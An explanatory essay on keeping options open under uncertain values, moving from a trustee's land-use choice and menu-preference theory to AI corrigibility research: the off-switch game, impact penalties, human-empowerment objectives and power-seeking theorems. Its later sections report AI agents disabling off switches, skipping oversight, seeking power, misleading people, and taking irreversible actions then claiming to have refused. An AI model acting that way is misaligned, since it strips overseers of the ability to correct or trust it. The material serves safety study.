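Suppose a trustee holds a plot of land for a town. The residents have not worked out whether they care more about wild land or about health, and the trustee thinks the two are equally likely. The numbers in this example are made up.

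| Use of the land | Worth if residents care most about wild land | Worth if residents care most about health |
|---|---|---|
| Nature reserve | 10 | 0 |
| Hospital | 2 | 8 |
| Park with a clinic | 7 | 6 |

The formula gives the following values.

| Menu | Best item for wild land | Best item for health | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve only | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Hospital only | 2 | 8 | 10 |
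| Park with a clinic only | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| Reserve or hospital | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Reserve or park with a clinic | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Hospital or park with a clinic | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| All three | 10 | 8 | 18 |

If the trustee had to commit today, the park with a clinic would be the best choice. But if the trustee can still choose either the reserve or the hospital later, keeping the park available adds nothing, because one of the other two will be better whatever the residents turn out to want. So a compromise that is a good choice now may not be worth paying to keep available.

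Averaged over the two tastes, the full menu is worth 9 and the best single use is worth 6.5. The difference of 2.5 is again quasi-option value, but here the uncertainty is about tastes rather than facts about a marsh.

A person who knew her future taste would value a menu only for its best item, so she would never prefer a two-item menu to each of its items alone. Someone who does must be unsure what she will want, but we can't tell from her ranking of menus which tastes she has in mind. Suppose she chooses among menus drawn from three dishes and always prefers a menu with more dishes. She may expect to crave one dish and care nothing for the other two, without yet knowing which one, or she may expect to have a first, second and third choice in an order she can't yet predict. Either expectation can produce the same ranking.

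Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini addressed this gap in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (2001) by letting menus include lotteries, such as a ticket that gives one of two dishes at random. Suppose her menu has dish 1 and a ticket for dish 2 or dish 3. If she will crave only one dish, she gains nothing from adding a ticket for dish 1 or dish 2. If dish 2 might be her first choice and dish 1 her second, she would want that ticket. Her ranking of such menus determines the set of possible tastes almost completely, provided each taste obeys the usual rules of expected value. Dekel and colleagues were mainly interested in people who cannot list everything that might happen. Such a person can still act as if she had a complete list of how she might come to feel about her options.

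Being unsure about future tastes is not always a reason to keep more in reserve. *Uncertain Future Preferences and Conservation* (Chichilnisky, Beltratti and Heal, 1998) models a society that uses up a fixed stock of something like oil. At some unknown date, people will start to value the oil either more or less than before. If the possible increase and decrease balance out on average, the society should use the oil exactly as if tastes would never change. Later generations would spread the remaining oil over time in the same way whether they valued it more or less, so learning their tastes would not change any decision. Chichilnisky and colleagues conclude that conserving more for future generations' sake requires believing that they will care more on average, not just that they may. If people also value the unused stock itself, as they might a forest, uncertainty can justify conserving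 either more or less. The trustee's land is different from the oil because the residents' tastes determine what the trustee should build.

### Values without a common scale

Kreps's formula adds what a reserve is worth to people who care about wild land to what a hospital is worth to people who care about health. The sum makes sense only if both columns of the table use the same unit. Assuming a common unit may be reasonable for one person choosing her dinner, but philosophers disagree about whether rival moral views can be measured in one.

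The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes someone who can save five people by killing one. She gives equal credence to utilitarianism, which counts total welfare, and to a view that absolutely forbids killing the innocent. To maximize expected value, she has to compare how bad four extra deaths are under utilitarianism with how bad one killing is under the other view. Neither view provides a way to make that comparison, and some philosophers think there isn't one.

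A person's choices among menus cannot determine the scale of the values under each of her possible tastes, because doubling all the values under one taste has the same effect in the formula as doubling that taste's probability. *Conditional Preference for Flexibility* (Sadowski, 2009) notes that earlier models could not separate the two, and tries to do so by letting a person's ranking of menus depend on information she receives. That would help measure how likely she thinks each of her own tastes is, but it would not show how to weigh one moral view against another.

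The land example shows when the missing scale matters. If waiting is free, the trustee can get 10 under one taste and 8 under the other, which is at least as good as any immediate choice under either taste. Multiplying the health column by ten would not change that. Now suppose that whatever the trustee builds after waiting is worth 10% less.

| Plan | Worth if wild land matters most | Worth if health matters most | Sum | Sum with the health column multiplied by ten |
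|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build the park with a clinic now | 7 | 6 | 13 | 67 |
| Build the hospital now | 2 | 8 | 10 | 82 |
| Wait, then choose | 9 | 7.2 | 16.2 | 81 |

Waiting is still better than building the park under both tastes, so the trustee can reject the park without a common scale. But compared with building the hospital, waiting is better by 7 if wild land matters most and worse by 0.8 if health does. The trustee should wait under the original scale but build the hospital now under the other. The option argument works without a common scale when waiting loses nothing, or when it is better than every alternative under every taste. Otherwise the trustee has to justify a particular scale.

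Philosophers have proposed several ways to compare values across moral views. The "common ground" approach uses something that two views agree about. If one view values only welfare and another values welfare and beauty, a unit of welfare can serve as the common measure. Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, similarly argues that comparisons are possible within classes of moral theories that share strong enough principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this approach offers little help in comparing utilitarianism with Kant's ethics, which sorts acts into those that satisfy a principle and those that violate it. A second proposal is that all moral views use a single universal scale, but it isn't obvious that they do. A third is to stretch or shrink each view's scale until its values have the same variance across all possible options. That would cancel the tenfold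 change in the table, but the result depends on how one counts the possible options, and there may be no principled way to count them.

Someone who gives up on comparing losses across views could follow whichever view seems most likely to be true. A trustee who thought health 51% likely to matter most would then build the hospital now, because waiting loses 0.8 on that view, and would ignore a 49% chance of losing 7. This seems reckless, and the encyclopedia includes the same objection, using a case in which an act slightly benefits a person but may gravely wrong animals.

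Sometimes a closer look at the options removes the need for a scale. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, describe an arborist and a baker who both claim a rare orange. Whatever one gets, the other seems to lose, until they realize that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. The trustee might find that the clinic could go in an empty building nearby, leaving the whole plot wild, and that this would satisfy one taste as well as the reserve would and the other as well as the hospital would. London and Mohseni prove that reflection has some chance of revealing such an option unless the person is already certain that none exists, but they do not show that the chance is large.

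### When a smaller menu is better

Under Kreps's first condition, extra options never hurt, but people often choose to have fewer. *Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) gives the standard model of this. In the morning, a woman prefers a vegetarian lunch to a hamburger, but she knows that by lunchtime she will crave the hamburger, so she may choose a vegetarian restaurant over one that serves both.

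Their formula for the value of a menu A is

U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y), taking each maximum over the items on the menu.

Here u is what a meal is worth to her when she can commit to it in advance, and v is how tempting it is at lunchtime. She picks the meal with the highest u + v, and the cost of self-control is the highest v available minus the v of the meal she picks. Suppose u is 10 for the vegetarian meal and 4 for the hamburger, and the vegetarian meal's v is 0.

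| Menu | Mild craving (hamburger's v is 3) | Strong craving (hamburger's v is 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian meal only | 10 | 10 |
| Both | 7 | 4 |
| Hamburger only | 4 | 4 |

With a mild craving, she resists the hamburger, but resisting lowers her utility by 3. With a strong craving, she eats it and is no better off than if she had gone to a hamburger restaurant. In this model, combining two menus never gives a menu better than the better one or worse than the worse one. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that temptations might instead add up, so that the combined menu is worse than either. *Temptation-Driven Preferences* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2009) reexamines whether the condition describes temptation well.

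Temptation weakens the case for keeping options open but does not overturn it. The 2001 model of Dekel and colleagues allows a person to value flexibility in some circumstances and commitment in others, and her ranking of menus shows when she values each. Besides avoiding temptation, she may want commitment because having fewer options gives her a strategic advantage or because she finds a long menu too complicated.

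The trustee's difficulty is that a fund flexible enough to pay for a reserve or a hospital can also pay for things that the principals would rather rule out today, and it may tempt the trustee as well as the principals. The trustee could exclude some uses in advance, for example by writing the exclusions into the fund's terms, while leaving the choice between the reserve and the hospital open.

### Learning what one wants, or having one's wants changed

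Kreps's formula evaluates each later choice by the person's taste at that time. This is right if the later taste shows what she wanted all along, but a change of taste can also come from a passing mood or someone's persuasion.

Suppose each resident favors the reserve on some days and the hospital on others, and these moods are noise. Their settled view is the average over the moods, in which the reserve and the hospital are each worth 5 and the park with a clinic is worth 6.5. A trustee who waits and then builds whatever the residents favor that day gets 5. If the residents changed their minds because they had discovered something, the same policy would bring 9 on average. The trustee sees them change their minds in both cases, but waiting is better than building the park only if they have learned something.

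People's moral judgments change over short periods. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), 404 people decided which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They returned for three to five sessions over up to two weeks, and the researchers repeated six of the cases twice in every session. On average, people changed their answer to the same case about 6–20% of the time, more often when the case involved more trade-offs. Some people came to rely on fewer facts about the patients. Others' answers seemed to vary at random, perhaps because of tiredness or wandering attention. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system that learns from people's choices should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore the noise, but the choices alone do not clearly show which is which.

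Their results are a warning for a trustee who plans to ask the principals once, at a later date, because a single answer is least reliable for the hardest choices, where waiting for an answer seems most valuable. The study covered only two weeks, so it cannot show whether people's answers become stable after years of thought.

Influence can be harder to detect than noise because it may produce steady answers. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people form their preferences partly by acting on them and talking about them. After choosing, people often value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, especially if their preferences were weak or uncertain beforehand. The wording of a question can also change the answer. More people favor a medical treatment when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate. A trustee who asks undecided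 principals what they want may therefore help create the answer.

Kreps's formula rewards manipulation. In the land example, the trustee can deliver 10 to residents who want wild land and 8 to residents who want a hospital. A trustee who gave every later taste equal authority would do best by persuading everyone to want wild land. Kanwal and Tran want AI developers to control how their systems influence people's preferences, so that the changes are ones people endorse on reflection.

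London and Mohseni offer a partial test. They assume that a person's present estimate of an option's value equals the average of the estimates she expects to have after reflection. If a resident can predict that an advertising campaign will make her like the hospital more, the campaign fails the test, because if she expected good reasons to like it more, she should like it more already. Their model covers only cases in which a person makes her existing commitments more precise, not experiences that transform her preferences. Random moods can still pass the test, because swings in both directions leave the average unchanged.

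The gain from waiting should therefore include only changes of mind that the principals would recognize as learning. These are hard to measure, and the principals may disagree about which changes qualify. It also matters whether the tastes belong to the same people. If a new generation cares more about forests than its parents did, nobody has learned anything, but the trustee may still owe the new generation what it wants.

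### Reflection takes effort

The widget firm learns next year's price just by waiting, but people can let a year pass without thinking about what they want. In that case, waiting only delays the benefits.

London and Mohseni show what the effort can achieve by extending a theorem I. J. Good published in 1967, that free information cannot lower a rational person's expected utility if her choice does not affect the facts she is learning about. Suppose the trustee knows that the residents care about health and values "a hospital" at 8. On reflection, the trustee sees that this could mean an emergency hospital or a long-term care hospital, one worth 11 and the other 5. Choosing "a hospital" without that distinction would have meant choosing a mixture of the two, worth 8 on average. The trustee can now choose the better one and gain 3.

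When reflection has a cost, London and Mohseni's rule is to continue only while the next round's expected gain is at least equal to its cost. If successive rounds would gain 3, 1.5 and 0.75, and each costs 1, the trustee should stop after two, with a net gain of 2.5. The cost of a round should include whatever the principals lose by waiting for it. The theorem assumes that each round gains less than the one before. This seems likely for a choice of hospital but less certain for people's deepest values, where a late realization might overturn everything before it.

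People also need suitable conditions for reflection. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that scarcity shifts attention from long-term concerns to immediate relief, and that hunger and mental strain change what people want. This partly supports accumulating resources first, because people who are short of money or under threat are poorly placed to work out their final values. But the argument applies only until the principals are secure enough to think. After that, more resources would not make reflection easier, and gathering them could delay it by taking time and attention.

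People may not be able to discover some of their values by reflection. Kanwal and Tran describe the philosopher John Dewey's view that people find and adjust their goals as they act, rather than choosing them beforehand. If Dewey is right, the residents might learn more from opening a small part of the plot as a reserve for a few summers than from years of discussion. The trustee would then have to spend some of the resources to find out how the rest should be used.

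## How have AI agents been designed to keep people's options open?

AI researchers face a version of the trustee's problem. Designers often set an agent's goal with a reward function, which scores each outcome, and they tend to leave out things people care about. Over the past decade, researchers have proposed several ways for an agent to act usefully while leaving people able to correct it. The designs differ in how the agent learns what people value and in whose options it protects.

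One example can illustrate all of these designs. A robot is bringing its owner a cup of coffee. If it takes the short route, the coffee arrives hot but the robot knocks over a vase. If it takes the long route, the vase survives but the coffee arrives cold, which is worth 0 to the owner. The short route is worth 2 to her if she does not care about the vase and −8 if she does. The robot estimates a 10% chance that she cares. On average, the short route is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 8 = 1, so a robot that chooses the route with the higher average value breaks the vase.

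### Letting the owner say no

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked when a robot would let a person switch it off. A robot with a fixed goal usually has a reason to prevent this because, as co-author Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". They instead considered a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, tell her its plan and wait for her to allow or stop it, or switch itself off.

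Let U be what the plan is worth to her, with being stopped worth 0. A rational person allows the plan only if U is positive, so waiting is worth E[max{U, 0}]. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with the better of its other two choices, is

Δ = E[max{U, 0}] − max{E[U], 0} ≥ 0.

The gain from waiting is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Its formula is the one for quasi-option value when nothing is lost by waiting, with the person's decision in place of the hydrologists' findings. In the coffee example, where stopping the robot sends it by the long route, waiting is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and acting at once is worth 1. The gain of 0.8 comes from the 10% chance of avoiding a loss of 8.

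The inequality depends on the owner's judgment. Suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability e. Waiting is then worth 1.8 − 2.6e, which is less than 1 if she errs more than about 31% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. They also derive a formula for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

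Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the chance that the person allows a plan worth U, π′ is how steeply that chance rises with U, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot gains more by waiting when it is less sure of the plan's value and when her approval tracks that value more closely. The term |μ| Pr(C) is the robot's expected loss if her interventions were unrelated to the plan's value.

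An overconfident robot is hard to stop. If the robot were certain that the owner did not care about the vase, waiting would be worth 2 − 2e, so even a 1% chance of a wrong answer would be a reason to act without asking. Designers cannot solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because it could not tell which plan to propose. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' calculations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that mistaken starting beliefs can undo the result. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarizes his argument as being that a robot that begins with the wrong idea of a person's values or rationality can still resist correction.

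Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out another limit. In their game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot that could also learn about the vase from the owner's letters might have a reason to disable its off switch, read them, and then decide. This would keep the robot's options open by taking away the owner's option of stopping it.

The game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, an assistant has some code for deleting files. The user knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the assistant knows which of the two the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, with these payoffs if the code runs:

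| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best reply is to allow the code only on the new system, which is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. The pair do better, averaging 1.75, if the assistant asks only about new code and runs old code without asking, since old code can do little harm. The assistant therefore avoids oversight when running old code, even though it shares the user's aims and she is perfectly rational.

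If the person knew everything the assistant knew, or if it could tell her all of it, always deferring would be one of the best plans. But Garber and colleagues prove that partial remedies can backfire, because the assistant may defer less to a slightly better-informed person. They also note Freedman and Gleave's 2022 finding that the original result holds only if answering doesn't lower the person's payoff. In the coffee example, the robot should stop asking once answering lowers the owner's payoff by more than 0.8.

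### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

The coffee robot had to know that the owner might care about the vase. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, designed an agent that does not need such knowledge. Their design relies on the fact that damage usually hinders many goals at once, as spilled paint hinders every goal that requires a clean floor. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue an assortment of goals may therefore preserve its ability to pursue the right one, even if the right one is not in the assortment.

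Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent its ordinary reward R minus a penalty:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could expect to earn on an extra goal i after taking action a in situation s. The symbol ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Suppose the coffee robot has three extra goals: arranging flowers in the vase, keeping the floor clean and watering the garden. If it does nothing, it could score 10 on each, for a total of 30. If it breaks the vase, it could score 0, 8 and 10. The changes add up to 12, which is 0.4 of the total, and the penalty is λ times 0.4. With λ at 10, the short route scores 2 − 4 = −2, so the robot takes the long one. With λ at 1, the short route scores 2 − 0.4 = 1.6, so the robot takes it and breaks the vase.

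Turner and colleagues tested agents in five gridworlds, which are small worlds made of squares. Each one tested whether an agent with a task to do would cause a particular side effect:

- pushing a crate into a corner from which nobody can retrieve it
- bumping into a person
- disabling its own off switch
- rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, collecting the reward and then putting the vase back to be smashed
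- stopping a pallet that is on its way to a person.

In the off-switch world, the agent could finish its task only by disabling the switch, so it passed if it left the switch alone. In the other four worlds, it passed if it finished the task without the side effect.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
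| Relative reachability, an earlier method | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Attainable utility preservation | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Same, but penalizing only losses of ability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Same, but compared with never having acted | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Same, but compared with the starting situation | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |

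The formula penalizes gains in ability as well as losses because an agent that avoids being switched off gains ability compared with doing nothing. If the formula penalized only losses, the agent could disable its off switch without penalty. The formula also compares each action with doing nothing at that step. If it instead compared the world with one in which the agent had never acted, the agent would keep being penalized for rescuing the vase, so it would put the vase back.

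Each agent normally had 30 random extra goals, though five were enough. One version, which learned by trial and error without a model of its world, failed by disabling the off switch. It looked only one step ahead, and the shutdown came later.

Attainable utility preservation does not use beliefs about the owner, so the coffee robot takes the long route whether the chance that she cares about the vase is 1% or 50%. In the example, the long route earns 0, while acting on a best guess earns 1. Turner and colleagues intend the method for a repeated process in which designers watch the agent, correct its reward function and let it continue. Keeping the vase intact has value because the designers may later correct the robot. Without such corrections, breaking the vase would still be irreversible, like the forest planner's choice, but waiting would bring no new information.

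In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) reports that the method also worked in complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die by simple rules. There it added little computation and did not reduce task performance. He also recast the problem as a game in which a person tells the agent its goal only later. The agent's best strategy is to maximize its expected performance over the goals it might receive, as Kreps's diner does when she chooses a menu before knowing her tastes.

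### Stopping just before the irreversible step

Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, describe an agent that balances earning reward now, learning what the reward should be, and preserving what they call option value. They remark that nobody would want a household robot that had to learn how the walls should be painted before it would bake a cake. A robot that always learned before acting when it was uncertain would be useless, and one that penalized every impact would avoid many good plans.

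They changed Turner and colleagues' penalty in two ways. The agent counts only losses, averaged over the reward functions r that it thinks people may have:

Impact(s, a) = E_r[max(Q_r(s, ∅) − Q_r(s, a), 0)].

Krasheninnikov and colleagues' agent also applies the penalty only when it picks its next action, choosing the action a with the highest Q(s, a) − λ × Impact(s, a). An agent that includes the penalty in its reward avoids any plan that leads to a large impact, whereas theirs can start such a plan, pause when the next step would destroy an option, and find out more.

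The coffee robot would set off along the short route and stop in front of the vase. Knocking the vase over loses 8 if the owner cares about it and nothing if she doesn't. The average impact is 0.8, the same as the gain from waiting in the off-switch game. With λ at 1, the robot pauses if the delay loses less than 0.8.

In one test, a robot in a small kitchen can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or avocado toast, but it cannot undo any of these steps. One source of evidence suggests that the owner wants cake, and another suggests toast. If one of the sources must be right, the robot should make dough, which can become either, and then stop. If both may be wrong, the owner may want pasta, so the robot should leave the flour alone.

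Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared seven ways of combining the evidence. Methods that gave weight to many possible goals saved the flour, while methods that relied on what the two sources had in common made dough. A designer therefore has to decide how far to rely on the evidence before the robot can work out which options are worth keeping. Their test covered only the preservation of options. The existing algorithms that combined learning with acting needed too much computation and worked only where options were not at risk.

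Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) combines several of these ideas. His agent has separate objectives for deferring to people, preserving their access to its off switch, telling the truth and limiting its impact with a version of attainable utility preservation. All of them take priority over its task, so no amount of success at the task could make up for disabling the switch. He proves an upper bound on the agent's chance of violating one of these objectives if it learns them with small errors.

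Recent work applies the same concerns to agents built on language models, which edit files, book travel and send messages. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts their actions into four classes: those that change nothing, those the agent can exactly undo, those it can only compensate for at a cost, and those it cannot repair. If an instruction arrives after an unsuitable action that nobody can exactly undo, better planning cannot remove the cost. The paper recommends redesigning the agents' tools, for example so that irreversible steps come last.

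Such agents do not reliably pause when they should. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents recognize when not to act, found some that took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that none of several trained versions of an agent learned to ask when a task left it unclear which contact the user meant.

### Counting what people can do

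A different approach is to measure people's options directly and have the agent increase them. In 2005, Alexander Klyubin and colleagues defined an agent's "empowerment" as the most information its actions can carry about what happens next, so an agent whose actions make no difference has no empowerment. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) uses an objective of this kind to train a coding assistant. The assistant helps programmers reach their next important decision, which it locates by finding where a language model is uncertain.

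Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure a person's power by how many goals she could reach:

power = log₂ Σ V(g)²,

where V(g) is the probability that she achieves goal g if she has it, and the sum covers all the goals she might have. Someone who can reliably reach any one of k goals has log₂ k bits of power. Squaring the probabilities favors reliable options, so a choice between two certain outcomes counts for more than a choice between two coin tosses.

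Suppose the coffee robot's owner could keep the vase in the hall, move it to the bedroom or give it away. She has log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, of power over what happens to it, and none once it is broken. The robot therefore has a reason to avoid breaking the vase without having to guess whether she likes it.

Heitzig and Potham simulated a robot and a person in a gridworld where a locked door kept the person from her goal. The robot did not know her goal and treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way.

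Heitzig and Potham's *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) derives a similar measure from axioms, such as the rule that adding an unreachable goal does not change a person's power. It then adds up power across people in a way that protects those who have least. The parameter ξ sets the strength of this protection. Taking away one person's last choice between two options cannot be offset by any gain to 2^ξ − 1 others who had the same choice, or three others if ξ is 2.

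Several of their propositions concern when a robot should wait. Suppose a person orders one of two irreversible actions, presses the wrong button 10% of the time, and values an outcome 1% less for each step of delay. Obeying at once gives her a discounted chance of about 89% of getting what she wants. Asking her to confirm once raises it to 96.4%, and asking twice lowers it to 95.8%. The robot should therefore ask once and then obey. If it kept asking forever, she would have no choice. It should also limit how many options it offers, since people choose less accurately from long menus.

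Heitzig and Potham's results on off switches are less reassuring. Their robot would usually let people pause it, unless they would do so too often or depend heavily on its help. But in most cases it would disable a button that destroys it, because losing its help for good would leave people with fewer options. By contrast, the robot in the off-switch game never gains by disabling its switch when the person is rational.

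They also expect, without formal analysis, that the robot might mislead people about how others will behave if the false belief helped them coordinate. It might gain more power than the people it serves, for instance by making discoveries that only it can understand. The evidence for the benefits comes only from one small gridworld and some simplified situations. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to break the approach.

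Counting goals without weighting them causes another problem. Suppose the short route got the robot to a bakery before it closed, so that the owner could choose among four pastries instead of getting a plain roll. Breaking the vase would leave her with four possible outcomes, or 2 bits, and sparing it would leave her with three, or 1.6 bits. This measure would have the robot break the vase, even if she loved it. Heitzig and Potham suggest weighting each goal by an updated estimate of how likely people are to have it. That makes the agent more useful but brings back the danger of mistaken beliefs.

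### Whose options?

The designs handle the vase differently partly because they count different people's options, or the robot's own.

| Design | What the robot does about the vase | Whose options it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Off-switch game | Asks before taking the short route | The owner's, through her power to say no |
| Attainable utility preservation | Takes the long route if λ is high enough | The robot's own ability to pursue various goals |
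| Krasheninnikov and colleagues | Stops in front of the vase and asks | The robot's ability to serve whatever goal the owner may have |
| Human empowerment | Spares the vase unless breaking it opens up more choices | Those of the people whom the designers include |

If the vase belongs to the owner's flatmate, asking the owner would not protect it. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied this problem in 400 randomly generated gridworlds, each with an assistant, its user and a bystander. They trained the assistant either to increase the user's empowerment or to infer and serve the user's goal, then checked whether the bystander had less influence over events than with an assistant that moved at random.

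The assistant disempowered the bystander in 27% to 96% of the gridworlds, depending on its objective and abilities. The 96% rate came from assistants that served the user's inferred goal and could freeze the bystander for three steps, which they did whenever the bystander moved near the user. With the same abilities, assistants trained to increase the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 27% of the gridworlds. In one layout, the bystander began trapped behind a box, and the assistant never moved the box because the user had nothing to gain.

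Yang and colleagues then added the bystander's empowerment to the objective. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned less as a result. Somebody has to decide how much each person's options should count, and Yang and colleagues note that this question has no correct answer.

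The agent's own options raise a harder problem. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Turner and others, proves that in many environments, for most reward functions, an agent does best by keeping its own options open. The argument relies on symmetry. Suppose the coffee robot can either let its owner switch it off tonight or stay on and choose among three jobs tomorrow, and each of these four choices leads to a different outcome. Of all the ways to assign four different values to the outcomes, being switched off gets the highest value in only a quarter of them, so the robot does better by staying on in the other three-quarters. With 99 jobs to choose from, it would do better by staying on in 99% of the assignments.

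*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result to many decision-making methods that aren't optimal. In his thesis, Turner adds that the tendency grows with the amount of power at stake. These theorems are based on counting possible goals, so they predict what a trained agent will do only if training doesn't favor the unusual goals for which giving up options is best. Designers can try to favor such goals, for example by building a robot that values its owner's ability to stop it.

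The theorems describe the agent's options, while the off-switch game and the empowerment objectives protect people's options. The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose the coffee robot locks the vase in a cupboard that only it can open. It can still arrange the flowers, clean the floor or take the vase out again, so attainable utility preservation imposes almost no penalty. But the owner can't use the vase unless the robot cooperates. Similarly, when an agent gathers flexible influence on people's behalf, what it could do for them later is an option for them only if they can direct it.

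## Does accumulating resources keep options open or close them?

Accumulating resources keeps options open when the trustee can later exchange those resources for whatever the principals turn out to want, but it closes options when it uses up something that money cannot replace and that the principals might have wanted for its own sake.

### The case for gathering flexible influence

The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, considered a future in which AI systems with fixed goals of their own compete with people who do not yet know theirs. He examined the assumption that an AI gains only a small advantage from knowing exactly what it wants and being able to start working toward it at once. Under this assumption, whatever plan such an AI could use to shape the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could use a matching plan to gain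 about as much "flexible influence". Their own AI would seek influence using methods as good as its rival's, rather than copying its rival's moves.

In the discussion below his post, Christiano described how an AI might serve a user whose values it doesn't know. One natural strategy is to get into a good position to influence the world and ask the user later. The user's request would be closer to asking the AI to make money and keep the user in control of it than to asking it to start a car company because car companies are profitable. Even an AI that understood nothing else about the user could look for a strategy that is useful for many different long-term goals.

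Unspent money works like an unexercised option, and growth adds to the choices available. Suppose a trustee has $20 million, and a hospital and a reserve each cost that much. If the fund grows to $30 million and prices stay the same, the trustee can still buy either one and have $10 million left over. If extra options never hurt, as Kreps assumed, the trustee can tell that the larger fund is at least as good without knowing what the principals want.

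This argument assumes that accumulated resources can later be converted into any option that was available at the start. Wei Dai, who questioned Christiano in the same discussion, noticed that people were using "strategy-stealing assumption" for two different claims. The first is that people can gain as much flexible influence as an AI with fixed goals, and the second is that this influence would then get them most of what they want. Only the second claim depends on convertibility.

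Wei Dai also described how the second claim could fail. A rival AI might use up resources that matter for human goals to get resources useful to itself. If an AI working for people did the same to keep up, the things people needed might be gone by the time they knew their goals. He then withdrew the objection because Christiano had proposed the policy only for an interim of perhaps 1,000 years, before anyone used most of the universe's resources.

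That answer works better for distant stars than for Earth. The things people seem most likely to value for their own sake, such as a particular forest, coast or city, are close by, and a growing economy uses nearby resources first. Accumulating before deciding could therefore consume only a tiny share of the universe but most of the things that nobody can replace.

The principals are also irreplaceable. Lukas Finnveden, another participant in the discussion, observed that some goals require people to survive so they can decide how to spend the resources, while others, such as making as many paperclips as possible, do not. If the principals die while their agent gathers resources, nobody is left to learn more, and the reason for deciding later disappears. Wei Dai added that the fastest way to gather resources might involve creating large numbers of suffering minds. People might refuse to do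 that, and if their AI did it for them, later wealth could not undo it.

### Does viatopia ask for accumulation?

The philosopher Will MacAskill has proposed a similar policy for whole societies. His *Viatopia* (2026), published by Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a viatopia as a halfway stage from which a society is likely to end up close to the best possible future, even if nobody can yet say what that future would be. Utopianism, by contrast, picks an ideal society and aims for it, while protopianism solves the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill wants people to aim for a good halfway stage rather than an ideal society because past utopias have usually looked terrible to later generations.

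He gives two comparisons. A teenager who has no idea what career to choose can still get a good education, and lost adventurers can still climb to higher ground and look around. The teenager is accumulating skills with many uses, while the adventurers are only gathering information and may use up supplies to do it.

MacAskill lists things that would help a society whatever it aims for, including material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, gains from trade and a very low risk of catastrophe. He separately lists conditions that help a society steer, including keeping options open, encouraging people to reflect on their values, and letting better arguments win over time. Viatopia therefore requires some accumulation, but not the most or the fastest possible. MacAskill asks whether to speed up AI to gain abundance or to slow down and invest in wisdom and security, and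 he leaves the details of a viatopia to later essays.

Elsewhere, MacAskill favors keeping options open by accumulating less, or by accumulating later. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests that societies could delay the large-scale use of resources in space and restrict who can claim them. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so a country or company that reached these resources first could outgrow all the others without fighting them. MacAskill also mentions international limits on how many chips or power stations countries build each year. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, he accepted that aiming for viatopia may mean getting some of AI's benefits later.

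Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, a newsletter version of the essay, formally defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. A rich society that was likely to choose badly would fail this test, however many options it had.

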